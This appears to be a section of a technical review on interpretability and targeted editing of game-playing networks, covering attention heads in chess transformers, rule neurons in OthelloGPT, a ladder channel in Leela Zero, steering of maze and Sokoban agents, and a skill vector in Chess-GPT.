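The strength of a neuron's activation can help to distinguish the concepts it is involved in. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider et al., 2026) links concepts to particular ranges of a neuron's activation. Intervening only within the relevant range did substantially less damage to other concepts and to general performance than switching off the whole neuron.

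### Why universal components make poor targets

A super weight is a poor target for changing a single behaviour, even though it is easy to find and has an enormous effect. Such an edit has to act differently on inputs where that behaviour is relevant, but the super activation is nearly the same for every prompt, so it carries almost no information about which fact, language or style the prompt involves. It works like a bias that the rest of the model depends on. Replacing it with its average should change very little, even though replacing it with zero ruins the model.

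Changing the strength of a super weight also offers little control. Yu and colleagues multiplied super weights by factors of up to 3, and some settings improved average accuracy, but only by a fraction of a percentage point. Removing some of Qin and colleagues' critical units does little, but removing the last one breaks the model. Neither result gives an editor a way to change one property by a moderate amount.

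Ranking components by general importance is therefore a misleading way to choose what to edit, because it puts the components the whole model depends on at the top of the list. Ghorbani and Zou avoided this problem in their image network by setting aside the filters that mattered most overall before they looked for filters specific to one class. It makes sense to do the same in language models by first locating the super weights and excluding them. Engineers who compress models already protect these weights. Yu and colleagues found that rounding weights to fewer digits did less harm when they kept the super weight at higher precision.

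## Attention heads that decide moves in chess networks

Some attention heads in chess networks have much more specific effects than a super weight. Removing one such head can change the score of a particular kind of move by several logits while hardly affecting other moves, which is what someone editing a network wants. The best-studied examples come from two networks, Maia-3 and Leela.

### Two networks with different goals

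Maia-3 predicts the move that a human player of a given rating would make. Monroe and colleagues trained it on fast games played on Lichess between January 2023 and July 2025, sampled to represent all skill levels equally. It comes in versions with 5, 23 and 79 million parameters. The largest predicts the human's move 57.1% of the time and the smallest 55.4%. Maia-3 plays directly from its policy, without search.

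The network takes the players' ratings as part of its input. In training, it learns two lists of 128 numbers, one for a rating of 0 and one for a rating of 5000, and it represents every other rating as a weighted average of the two. A rating of 700 is 86% the first list and 14% the second, and a rating of 2500 is half of each. The input for each square includes these averaged numbers along with the square's piece. A researcher can therefore change the level of play without changing the board or the weights.

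Leela is trained to win rather than to imitate. Sandmann and colleagues explain that its training games come from self-play, in which a tree search chooses each move. The policy head learns to predict how often the search visited each move, and the value head learns to predict the result of the game. The network learns to reproduce in a single pass what the search found by examining many positions. Jenner and colleagues studied a version trained on the searches of an earlier Leela network. Its feed-forward blocks have only 1,024 neurons, a third of the usual number for a transformer of its width, so attention heads make up an unusually large part of the network.

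In both networks, the logit of a move depends only on the final activations at the squares the piece leaves and lands on. Information about the rest of the board has to reach these squares through attention. When a head calculates how relevant one square is to another, both networks add a term that can reflect how the pieces move, so a head can, for example, favour squares a knight's move apart.

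### A head that looked like a fork detector

A *fork* is a move that attacks two pieces at once. If a knight forks the king and queen, the opponent must respond to the check and usually loses the queen. Litman (2026), in *When does a chess transformer see a knight fork*, looked for the layer at which the 5-million-parameter Maia-3 identifies these forks. He collected 500 of them from human games, set the rating to 2700 and applied the logit lens at 18 points in the network. The fork's logit typically jumped after the attention heads of layer 5, the sixth of eight layers (numbering starts at 0). One of them, head 5, had a geometric term that closely matched how a knight moves.

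Litman then removed the heads of this layer one at a time in 100 fork positions. Removing head 5 lowered the fork's logit by 2.94 on average, while removing any other head changed it by at most 0.14. If the other moves' logits stay the same, a drop of 2.94 reduces a fork's probability from 90% to 32%. The fork stopped being the model's first choice in 62 of the 100 positions when head 5 was removed, and in at most 11 when any other head was removed.

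It would be natural to call head 5 a fork detector, but the controls in the same study already gave some reason for doubt. These controls used the logit lens, so they concern the whole layer. Litman recorded where each move's logit first exceeded 2.5:

| Move | Share first exceeding 2.5 after layer 5's attention |
|---|---|
| Knight fork of king and queen | 92% |
| Same knight move, queen deleted (check only) | 70% |
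| Same knight move, king relocated (attack on queen only) | 32% |
| Same knight move, attacking neither | 6% |
| Second-best move in the original position | 18% |

The low figure for second-best moves makes it unlikely that layer 5 is simply where the network selects good moves in general. But layer 5 showed little sign of a separate fork feature. Most plain checks also crossed the threshold there, although only 34% of them were the model's first choice. Through most of the network, the fork's logit was close to what adding the effects of the check and the attack on the queen would give, and it was about 1.5 logits higher only near the end.

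### Pawn forks and pointless knight moves

The controls changed what the knight attacked, but the tested move was nearly always a knight move, so head 5 could be responding to something about knights. A pawn can also fork a king and queen, but removing head 5 had almost no effect on pawn forks, changing the average logit by +0.10 over 250 examples.

Further tests compared knight moves of different quality. A "good" move was the model's first choice, and a "bad" one ranked low and had a probability of at most 2%. An "attacking" move created a threat that the opponent had to answer, while a "quiet" one attacked nothing new.

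| Move | Average change in logit without head 5 |
|---|---|
| Knight fork of king and queen | −2.94 |
| Good attacking knight move | −0.67 |
| Good quiet knight move | −0.30 |
| Pawn fork of king and queen | +0.10 |
| Bad attacking knight move | +0.27 |
| Bad quiet knight move | +0.78 |

A positive number means that removing the head raised the move's logit, so the head normally suppresses that move. In a later summary, Litman therefore describes the head's distinctive role as suppressing "aimless" knight moves, such as moving a well-placed knight from the centre for no reason. The head also suppressed empty threats. When a knight move attacked a queen that could simply move away, removing the head raised the move's logit by 0.56.

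The new label fits the data much better, but the effect on forks is still almost four times as large as the effect on pointless moves. Suppression is the head's main function only in terms of frequency, because forks are rare, while most positions with a knight on the board offer at least one poor quiet move. Part of the pattern also comes from defining good and bad moves by the model's own policy. A move that the head has pushed down is more likely to have a low probability and so to count as bad. This selection can't explain why the head has so little effect on pawn forks.

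### What an edit based on the first label would break

Suppose a chess coach removes head 5, the "fork detector", to make a practice opponent that overlooks forks. The model would then miss most of the knight forks it used to play, so the edit would pass an obvious test. It could also pass a locality test on pawn moves.

The edit would fail to generalize, because the model would still find pawn forks. It would also make the coach's opponent play its knights worse, even in positions with no fork. Good knight moves would lose between 0.3 and 0.7 logits, and pointless ones would gain about 0.8. If the other logits stayed the same, a pointless move with a 2% probability would rise to about 4%.

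Strengthening the head to make the model find more forks would have the same problem with pawns, and it would further suppress quiet knight moves that the model already rates poorly. Litman didn't play games with an edited model, so we don't know how much an edit would weaken its play. But the measurements are enough to predict which moves would change. The coach could have learned this beforehand by testing forks by another piece and knight moves that aren't forks.

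### How the rating changes which heads matter

Both studies of head 5 used a high rating. In September 2026, Litman tested whether the same heads matter at other ratings, using the 23-million-parameter version, which has eight layers of 16 heads. With the weights frozen, Litman removed each of the 128 heads in turn at 19 ratings from 700 to 2500.

To summarise the results, Litman calculated a *causal centre of mass*, which is the average layer of the heads, weighted by how much the removal of each one changes the move's logit:

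centre of mass = Σ (layer × absolute change in logit) / Σ (absolute change in logit)

For knight forks, the centre of mass moved 0.88 layers deeper between ratings of 700 and 2500. For forks by pawns, bishops and rooks, it moved between 0.52 and 0.55 layers deeper. The centre of mass moved deeper at each of the 18 rating steps for all four pieces, but not at a constant rate. For knights, almost two thirds of the shift had happened by a rating of 1200.

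Litman had predicted that tactics would instead appear in earlier layers as skill rose. A different measure, based on the logit lens, confirmed the shift to later layers. The fork's rising probability doesn't explain the shift, because the centre of mass for blunders that lose a piece also moved 0.21 to 0.32 layers deeper, even though those blunders became less probable as the rating rose. The shift didn't grow with puzzle difficulty and was similar for checkmates in one, two and three moves.

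Head 8 of layer 2 contributed about 0.5 to 0.75 logits to forks at every rating, whichever piece made the fork. As the rating rose, head 2 of layer 5 and head 12 of layer 7 became four to eight times as important for knight forks, and by 2500 they accounted for about 30% of the total effect of all heads. The layer 2 head's share fell because the total grew.

A simplified example with only two heads shows how this works:

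| | Low rating | High rating |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a head in layer 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Effect of a head in layer 5 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Early head's share | 75% | 33% |
| Centre of mass | 2.75 | 4.0 |

The early head's share falls by more than half, but removing the head still lowers the fork's logit by 0.6, so the smaller share doesn't show that the head is safe to remove. Whether that loss changes the model's choice can depend on the rating. If the fork leads the next-best move by 0.5 logits at the low rating and by 2 at the high rating, and the other move's logit stays the same, removing the head changes the choice only at the low rating.

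The absolute effect is therefore a better guide to how an edit will change a logit, while the share describes how the effect is divided among the heads. Both depend on the rating. If an editor identified the two late heads at a rating of 2500 and removed them to stop knight forks, the edit would have much less effect at 700, where the heads contribute a quarter to an eighth as much.

A component's importance can change with the rating even when the weights don't, because the rating changes the activations on which the weights act. The mechanism is easiest to see in Maia-3's predecessor, Maia-2, which *Playing Dumb* (2026) also studies with the board and weights held fixed. Maia-2 adds a term that depends on the two players' ratings to the attention *queries*, the numbers that determine what each head attends to. The same head can therefore collect different information at different ratings.

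Litman removed one attention head at a time, so the results don't cover feed-forward blocks and may miss heads that can substitute for each other. The interpretation of the heads is more tentative than the measurements because it comes from looking at attention maps, the kind of evidence that first made head 5 in the smaller model look like a fork detector. The early head seems to find valuable pieces that stand near each other on diagonals, while the head in layer 5 attends in a knight's pattern, as head 5 does. This would explain why the early head helps with every kind of fork and the later one mainly with knight forks.

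### A single attention entry that carries a future move

Some of Leela's attention heads help the network take future moves into account without any search. Jenner and colleagues give the example of a position in which White wins by sacrificing a knight on g6. Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. To choose the knight move for the right reason, the network needs information about the rook move, which is the third move counting both players' moves.

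Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept the roughly 22,500 that Leela solved but a much smaller network found difficult. For each puzzle, they altered the board slightly, for example by adding a pawn, so that the winning move no longer worked. They chose alterations that changed Leela's preferred move but had little effect on the smaller network, so that the comparison would pick out more than simple rules of thumb.

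They then patched activations from the altered board into the original run, one square and one layer at a time. They measured the change in the *log odds* of the correct first move, which are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the move's probability. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. The average reduction was only 0.55 for the most influential of the 61 squares that had no obvious role in the puzzle. Leela therefore stores important information about the future move on the square where that move will land.

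When they patched whole heads, head 12 of layer 12 (L12H12) stood out. Each head has a 64 × 64 grid of *attention entries*, which set how much information each square receives from each other square. In L12H12, the entry for information flowing from the third move's landing square to the first move's landing square was often large. In the example, this entry is for information flowing from h4 to g6.

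Setting this one entry to zero reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18% or less. Removing the head's other 4,095 entries together had a much smaller effect. The whole network has about 1.5 million attention entries, so this is an extreme case of concentration within a single calculation. But the large effects occurred in a minority of puzzles, and the important entry's position in the grid depends on which squares the moves land on, so an editor can't suppress look-ahead by deleting one fixed entry the way one can delete a super weight.

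Look-ahead also involves many other heads. Jenner and colleagues found 78 heads whose attention follows the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. In puzzles with more than three moves, they took the heads matching the piece that makes the third move and cut the links leading out of that move's landing square. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles. Doing the same in the heads for other pieces had little effect. These heads seem to compute which moves the piece could make after it arrives, while L12H12 passes information back to the first move.

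The third line of evidence comes from a *probe*, a small model trained to predict a piece of information from the network's activations. It identified the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights. A probe can't prove that the network uses the information, but together with the interventions it is strong evidence that the network does.

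L12H12 affects Leela's evaluation of positions as well as its choice of moves, because the policy and value heads share the 15 layers below them. Intervening on L12H12 reduced the value head's estimate of the log odds of winning by 0.49. Editing it to change the policy would also change the evaluations that tree search uses.

### Different puzzles depend on different heads

In 83% of the puzzles used by Jenner and colleagues, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually by capturing a sacrificed piece, so the average over all puzzles mostly reflects sacrifices. In the other 17%, L12H12 mattered much less, and removing the single entry did less harm than removing all the others.

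In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) sorted puzzles by which of three consecutive moves land on the same square. L12H12 was the most important head when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved and the player's next move landed elsewhere. Patching it lowered the log odds by 0.73 in these puzzles. Two heads in layer 11 mattered more when all three moves landed on the same square. No head had a strong effect when the three landing squares were all different.

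L12H12 mattered most when the sequence ended in checkmate. Another head in the same layer, L12H17, was more active in sequences without mate, and it played a major role only in longer puzzles. Weakening L12H12 to make Leela play fewer sacrifices would probably make it miss mating attacks and leave much of its other look-ahead in place.

Cruz also found that the network uses information about the fifth move and, more weakly, the seventh. L12H12 helped carry this information too, so its role depends more on the pattern of landing squares than on how far ahead the move is. In puzzles with two almost equally good continuations, disrupting the third move of one often made the first move of the other more likely. This is evidence that Leela considers alternative lines, although Cruz notes that the experiments can't distinguish real planning from sophisticated pattern matching. Sandmann and colleagues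 found the same look-ahead signals in many puzzles that Leela solves in its middle layers but gets wrong in its final output.

### Tracing features through a newer Leela

Whole heads may be too coarse a unit, since a head can carry several kinds of information. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) therefore divided the computation more finely in BT4, a newer Leela network with 15 layers of 32 heads each. For every attention layer and feed-forward block, they trained a substitute that approximates its output with 16,384 features, of which 30 are active at each square. They then removed features to see how the probability of a move changed.

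In one position, White's queen, supported by a bishop on d3, can give checkmate by capturing a pawn on h7. BT4 gave this move a probability of 28.8% and ranked another capture higher, at 35.8%. Lin and colleagues found three features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, that carry information about the bishop's control of h7. Cutting the link from d3 to h7 in all three lowered the mating move's probability only from 28.8% to 23.4%.

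Subtracting twice each feature's normal contribution lowered the probability to 0.7%. This removes the features and also adds the opposite signal to the residual stream. The drop shows that later layers are sensitive to this information, but the small effect of cutting the links suggests that the network doesn't depend on these three features alone.

A single feature had a much larger effect in the same position. It detects the player's own pawns, and removing it on the square g2 raised the probability of checkmate from 28.8% to 90.6%. Taking the real pawn off the board had almost the same effect, raising the probability to 91.7%. Lin and colleagues conclude that the network overvalued this pawn's defensive role. The feature would still be a bad target for a permanent edit, because removing it on every square would probably disrupt play in positions where the player's pawns matter.

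Across many positions, the features behind different moves overlapped little. Lin and colleagues took the 100 most influential features for each of the model's two top-ranked moves and divided the number in both sets by the number in either. This overlap averaged 7.1%, or about 13 shared features from each set of 100. It was only 1.6% when the model was confident in its top move, and 13.7% when both moves started from the same square. Two random sets would overlap by 0.2%.

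Most of the important features for the alternative move are different, which is encouraging for someone who wants to change one move in one position. It is less helpful for changing a general property such as caution, which has to hold across thousands of positions. The comparison doesn't test whether the same features matter for similar moves in other positions. The substitutes are also imperfect copies that, in some layers, miss over a third of the variation in the original output. The traced pathway may therefore omit some of what the network uses, and a feature that seems unimportant in it may still matter.

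## Neurons and channels behind decisions in Othello, Go and maze networks

In the chess networks, removing one attention head could change the choice of a particular kind of move. Networks that play Othello and Go or solve mazes also have components with identifiable functions, but the best-studied ones are neurons and channels. Some behaviours may depend mostly on a single channel and others on hundreds of neurons.

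### Many small rules in OthelloGPT

In Othello, each move must trap at least one of the opponent's pieces in a straight line between the new piece and another of the player's own. The trapped pieces then change colour. OthelloGPT is an eight-layer transformer with 25 million parameters. It receives the list of moves so far and predicts which moves are legal next. Its training games consisted of random legal moves, so it learned the rules but no strategy.

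The model first reconstructs the board and then uses it to find the legal moves. From about the middle of the network, a probe can predict with over 99% accuracy whether each square is empty and, if not, whose piece it holds.

Both stages seem to rely on many local rules instead of one compact algorithm. For example, one neuron in layer 1 implements the rule that if the opponent has just played A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, B4, C4 and D4 now belong to the opponent. The rule doesn't depend on whose pieces were on B4 and C4, so it is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct the result.

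Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, automated the search for such neurons. For each neuron, they fitted a *decision tree* that predicts its activation from the answers to up to four successive yes-or-no questions. Each question could concern the state of any square, the latest move or which pieces had just changed colour. If the tree predicts the activation well, it provides a short rule for when the neuron is active.

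In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons (45%). Neurons that followed rules were most common in layers 5 and 6, where the model computes which moves are legal.

Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, found a different trend in a model for a 6 × 6 board. Zhang replaced each feed-forward block with a substitute with 8,192 features, few of which are active at once, and fitted trees to these features instead of to neurons. For 58.1% of the features in layer 0, a tree predicted almost perfectly when the feature was active. The share was only 1.8% in layer 5. Some features in layer 0 are easy to describe because they detect a particular move.

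Singh and colleagues' trees had to predict how strongly a neuron was active, while Zhang's only had to predict whether a feature was active, so their scores are not directly comparable. Zhang suggests that Singh and colleagues' trees fitted less well because single neurons mix several features, and this may be part of the reason.

### Replacing and removing rules

Singh and colleagues then replaced each well-described neuron with its tree, several layers at a time. OthelloGPT still predicted legal moves accurately. Removing the same neurons, or fixing them at their average activation, reduced accuracy sharply, especially in layers 5 and 6. The trees therefore preserve most of what the rest of the model uses from these neurons, although the neurons that no tree described well were left unchanged.

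In a more specific test, they removed only the neurons for one rule. A move to H3, for example, can be legal because of a diagonal line of pieces or a row. For each of the 60 playable squares, they picked one diagonal and one row or column, and randomly made one the target and the other the control. They set every neuron whose tree matched the target line to zero, then compared positions with only the target line to positions with only the control line. The results below are for the 48 squares outside the central 4 × 4 area.

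| Effect of removing the target line's neurons | Target line present | Control line present |
|---|---|---|
| Average drop in the move's logit | 1.85 | 0.68 |
| Cases where the move kept under 10% of its probability | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Cases where the move kept under 1% of its probability | 7.7% | 0.8% |
| Legal-move accuracy afterwards | 99.8% | 99.9% |

The edit clearly affected the target line more than the control line, but it did not fully suppress the move, and its effect was not limited to the target. In about two thirds of the target positions, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability, so other parts of the model must support it too. A third line may also have made the move legal in some positions. The paper's abstract reports a five- to tenfold difference between target and control, which holds for the cases where the move lost nearly all its probability. The average drop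 in the logit was only 2.7 times as large for the target as for the control.

The damage on the control line probably arises partly because one neuron can respond to several lines that make the same move legal. The gap between target and control narrowed when Singh and colleagues included the 12 squares nearest the centre, which they suggest share more of their neurons.

Legal-move accuracy hardly reflects this, because a prediction counts as an error only when an illegal move outranks a legal one. In one position, ablation lowered the logit of D1 from 8.6 to 4.0. That cut the move's probability by about 99%, but the typical illegal move had a logit of only 2.2, so the prediction still counted as correct. An editor who checked only accuracy would conclude that the edit had done almost nothing.

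### Where single-neuron rules fall short

It has been harder to explain with single neurons how the network changes the colours of trapped pieces. Some neurons do seem to handle particular cases. For example, one in layer 1 activates when a new piece traps a diagonal line of pieces that ends at C2. In one experiment, a researcher therefore assigned neurons to rules, each defined by an end square, a direction and the number of pieces to change. For each move, the researcher kept only the neurons whose rules applied and set all the others to their average activations.

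In most layers, this reproduced the colour changes no better than averaging every neuron in the layer. It did better only in later layers, where so many neurons matched a rule that a large number stayed on. The failure is stronger evidence against this set of rules than against rules in general, and a programming error is possible because the researcher had thoroughly checked only one example. Still, the failure shows the risk of generalizing from a few convincing neurons to a whole mechanism.

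The model spreads the rules over many neurons but seems to store the board only once, at least in a form that a simple probe can read. Singh and colleagues trained probes that read the board after layer 5 with 99.4% accuracy, then deleted the directions in the residual stream that the probes used. New probes trained on what remained were 33% accurate, no better than guessing. An edit to this representation of the board could therefore affect every rule that uses the edited square.

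### A channel for reading ladders in Go

Leela Zero is an open-source Go program, separate from the chess engine Leela. Its strongest network has 40 blocks (the equivalent of layers) of 256 channels each, and 47 million parameters. It learned from self-play and tree search, as Leela did.

*Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (Du, 2023) studied how the model reads *ladders*. In a ladder, one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board, forcing a reply with each move, and captures the whole group at the edge. But if the defender already has a stone in the ladder's path, called a ladder breaker, the group escapes, so starting the ladder is usually a mistake.

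Du built 50 pairs of boards that differed in whether they contained a breaker. The network gave the move that continues the ladder a typical probability of 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one. Du then patched activations from the board with a breaker into the run on the board without one, and measured how much of the difference in log probability each patch reproduced. An effect of 100% means the patched network responds as if the breaker were there.

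Patching channel 118 in the first five blocks had an effect of 79.9%, which corresponds to a typical probability of 5.6% for the ladder move. Channel 244 had the next-largest effect, 15.7%. The patch to channel 118 replaced 1,805 of the 3.7 million numbers that all the blocks output.

The first five blocks are almost the earliest this is possible, because information can spread by at most two squares per block and, in one example, needed at least four blocks to travel from the breaker to the move. Du takes this early timing as evidence that the network uses a simple rule of thumb instead of playing the ladder out internally. Some other channels seemed to play it out, but they had no effect on the decision.

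The concentration is limited to one stage of the calculation. Du traced the inputs to channel 118 back to 154 combinations of block and channel, which together reproduced only 31.5% of the ladder reading. After the first blocks, the information spreads over many channels again, so an ablation study of only the later blocks would miss the bottleneck at channel 118.

### What the ladder edit leaves out

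Editing channel 118 alone would not change how Leela Zero handles most ladders. Ladders can run in four directions, which are all the same to a human player, but Du's result covers only those that run from the upper right to the lower left. The network handles the other three about equally well, using separate channels that also appear early.

When Du moved one stone so that the board no longer contained a ladder, the policy changed completely but channel 118's activations stayed almost the same, so this channel does not detect ladders either. It seems to indicate something about the path ahead, which later blocks use if there is a ladder. Permanently changing the channel could affect positions without ladders, and Du did not measure how much.

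Du also found that the network uses the top edge of the board to store information about passing. The policy head calculates the logit for passing mostly from this edge, but the third row from the bottom also contributes a little. Du therefore predicted that attractive moves on that row would make the network more likely to pass. Du constructed a board with such moves and compared it with rotated and reflected versions, which are equivalent in Go. The network gave passing a probability two to three times as high on the constructed board as on the other versions.

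Du changed only the board, not the network, so this is a successful prediction and not a targeted edit. But it suggests that strengthening the network's preference for moves on that row would probably also raise the probability of passing, through the same weights.

### Redirecting a maze agent

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a convolutional network with 3.5 million parameters that moves a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right 5 × 5 corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes to the corner.

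In mazes where the two routes split, the mouse has to choose between them. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes. A prediction based on three distances, such as the number of steps to the cheese, was right 82.4% of the time, so the choice depends partly on the layout.

One layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels of 16 × 16 activations. Mini and colleagues visually identified 11 channels whose positive activations track the cheese's location in the maze. They tested these channels by replacing their activations with those from other mazes. The mouse's most likely move at the split changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore carry mostly, but not only, the cheese's location.

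They then set a single activation in one of these channels, channel 55, to 5.5. This changed one of the layer's 32,768 activations, and the mouse often went to the corresponding place in the maze and ignored the real cheese.

Channel 55 would not have stood out in an ablation test. In an earlier blog post with the same title (Turner, Mini and colleagues, 2023), the team reported that setting the whole channel to zero only slightly weakened the agent's tendency to go to the cheese. The other channels still carried the cheese's location, but a strong false signal in one channel can override them. A component can therefore be nearly unnecessary for a behaviour and still give an editor considerable control over it.

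### Where the redirection failed

The edit worked best near the route from the mouse's starting point, at the bottom left, to the top-right corner. In the comments on the blog post, a team member estimated success rates of roughly 50% for the top-left corner and 14% for the bottom-right. The mouse tended to ignore distant false targets, as it sometimes ignores real cheese.

For a more precise measure, Mini and colleagues calculated the geometric average of the probabilities of each correct step towards a target. On 13 × 13 mazes, this average was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. Putting real cheese at the target gave a higher average than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese.

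These numbers are averages per step, not success rates. For a ten-step route with an average of 0.647, the probability that the mouse walks it without a wrong step or pause is 0.647¹⁰, or about 1%. With an average of 0.695, it is about 3%. The measure doesn't count cases where the mouse reaches the target after a detour.

They also tried steering the network with a "cheese vector", which they computed by subtracting the layer's activations in a maze without cheese from those in the same maze with cheese, both with the mouse at its starting point. Across 100 mazes, subtracting this vector from the activations at every later step greatly reduced the probability of turning towards the cheese at the split.

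The cheese vector worked in other mazes only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original place. Adding the vector instead of subtracting it had no effect. In many mazes, subtracting it had the same effect as removing the cheese from the picture, although in a few the mouse behaved differently.

A second vector, for the top-right corner, also worked in only one direction. Adding it drew the mouse to the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the mouse away. An editor therefore cannot assume that a steering vector that works well in one direction will also work in reverse. Combining the two vectors made the mouse ignore the cheese and go to the corner.

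### A goal or a belief about location

The team described channel 55 as part of the mouse's motivation to seek cheese. A reader of the blog post objected that the channel might only represent where the cheese is. Moving the cheese should change the mouse's information about the cheese's location, but not its goal.

The team replied that a motivation is ultimately made of simple computations, and that the target's location is one part of the circuit that draws the mouse to it. They added that different channels seem to trigger cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions. Channel 42, for example, affected the mouse only in certain parts of the maze.

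The experiments fit the reader's interpretation better. The channels' activations move with the cheese, and subtracting the cheese vector usually has much the same effect as hiding the cheese. If the channels set how strongly the network pursues cheese, adding the vector should have made the mouse pursue it more, but it had no effect. The team's point about separate triggers may still be right, but it concerns how later layers use the channels.

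Changing where the cheese seems to be can redirect the mouse only if the rest of the network still makes it go to that location. The reader argued that edits to beliefs would become less predictable in agents that make complicated plans, and a member of the team agreed that this kind of redirection was unlikely to be practical for very advanced AI.

### Several targets in the same channels

A later study, *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, examined an agent in the game Heist, where the agent must collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open locks on the way to a gem. The study comes from a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town and uses a smaller network with five convolutional layers.

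The same channels in this network respond to all the targets, including the different keys, and their average activation depends on which target is present. Strongly negative activations mark the regions that the agent still has to visit, and they rise towards zero as it collects the keys.

In a test maze without locks, the agent took the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in the fourth convolutional layer made it take the green key first 94% of the time. Raising all the activations probably makes the game look further advanced, as if the agent already had the blue key. Subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key 52% of the time, which this explanation doesn't predict.

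The edit with the cleanest result in this study was therefore also the least targeted, since it changed the whole layer by the same amount, but nobody could have predicted which number leads to which key. Setting activations to zero in chosen regions was more predictable. Doing this in three arms of a four-armed maze always sent the agent to the fourth. Editing 13 of the 32 channels was enough to keep the agent out of a region, and leaving out one of those 13 could lower the success rate by up to 25%.

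Most of these results come from one saved version of one small network, but they still show that dedicated channels in an agent with one target are weak evidence that an agent with several targets will have them.

### Plans in a Sokoban network

In the puzzle Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examines a network that learned the game by trial and error on 10 × 10 levels. The network has three layers of 32 channels each, runs through them three times before every move, and keeps its activations from one move to the next.

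A person can read the network's plan directly from its channels. Some channels show that a box will move up, down, left or right from a given square, and others show the player's own steps. Taufeeque and colleagues counted 59 of these *path channels* among the network's 96 channels. The other 37 mostly hold short-term information, such as the next action and the positions of the targets.

To test this division, they erased what a group of channels had stored from the previous step and let the network recompute the activations from the current board. Erasing the path channels' stored values lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing those of the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Doing the same to 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%, so group size alone doesn't explain the difference.

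They also edited the channels to make the agent take a different action from the one it would have chosen:

| Edited channels | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Next action, copied to the whole board | 99.7% |
| Next action, at the player's square | 98.9% |
| Paths of boxes and player | 88.1% |
| Paths of boxes only | 86.3% |
| Paths of player only | 53.2% |

The next-action channels come just before the output, which helps to explain their near-perfect score. They give control over one move but reveal little about the plan behind it. The score for the player's paths was low because those channels matter only when the player isn't pushing a box, and the test included moments when it was. Edits based on earlier probes did worse, at 82.5% for boxes and 20.7% for the player, because the probes also relied on channels that merely correlate with the plan.

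Taufeeque and colleagues also explained how the network builds its plan. Small grids of weights extend each path one square at a time, forwards from the box and backwards from the target. When a path hits a wall, negative activations spread back along it and erase it. Other weights make competing directions suppress each other. When the researchers removed the weights between the "down" and "right" channels for boxes, two equally good routes both stayed active instead of one suppressing the other.

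This understanding led to a weight edit that improved the network. On levels much larger than those in training, long paths tended to fade before they were complete. Multiplying the weights that extend paths by 1.4 allowed the network to solve a 40 × 40 level, and a factor of 1.2 was enough for a 16 × 16 zigzag level that the original network had failed. These levels were selected, so the results don't show how the edit affects ordinary levels. The path channels, the weights that extend them and the competition between directions also appeared in four other networks trained from different random starts.

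### How concentration relates to clean edits

The behaviours differ greatly in how many components carry them, and the most concentrated one did not have the cleanest edit.

| Behaviour | Components involved | Reach of the edit | Known limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ladder reading in Leela Zero | Mostly 1 of 256 channels, in the first 5 blocks | 80% of a real breaker's effect | One ladder direction out of four |
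| Cheese-seeking in the maze | At least 11 of 128 channels in one layer | One activation often redirects the mouse | Weak far from its usual route |
| Planning in Sokoban | 59 of 96 channels | 88% of actions changed | Player's paths matter only between pushes |
| One legal line in OthelloGPT | All neurons with a matching rule | Logit falls by 1.85 | Control line falls by 0.68 |

The more concentrated a behaviour is, the fewer components an editor has to change. Whether the edit also affects other behaviour depends more on what those components represent and which later components use them. In Sokoban, the plan occupies more than half of the channels, but each path channel has a clear meaning at each square, so an editor can change one step of the plan. Leela Zero's channel 118 is a much smaller target, but it is also active when there is no ladder, so editing it could affect those positions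 too.

There is less evidence on the edits' side effects than on their success. Of the edits in the table, only the OthelloGPT one came with a matched control for a behaviour that should have stayed the same. That control measured only whether moves remained legal, because a model trained on random moves has no playing strength to measure. Leela Zero can play well or badly, but Du tested the edit only on ladder positions and played no games, so the edit's effect on playing strength is unknown.

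## Edits meant to change how well a chess model plays

Researchers have also edited Chess-GPT, Maia-2 and Leela to change how well they play. Some of these edits improved play over whole games, while others only raised a score on selected positions.

### A skill vector for Chess-GPT

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two language models, known as Chess-GPT, on 16 million human games from Lichess. The models read each game as text and learn only to predict the next character. One has 8 layers and 25 million parameters, and the other has 16 layers and 50 million parameters.

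The training text didn't include the players' ratings, but a probe on the larger model distinguished players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a probe on a network with random weights. Estimating the players' strength helps the model predict their moves.

Karvonen used this estimate to build a steering vector, the *skill vector*, in three steps:

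1. Run 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak players through the model, and save the residual stream after each layer between turns 25 and 35.
2. For each layer, subtract the average over the weak players' games from the average over the strong players' games.
3. Multiply the result by a small scale factor and add it to the residual stream at every character, in a chosen range of layers.

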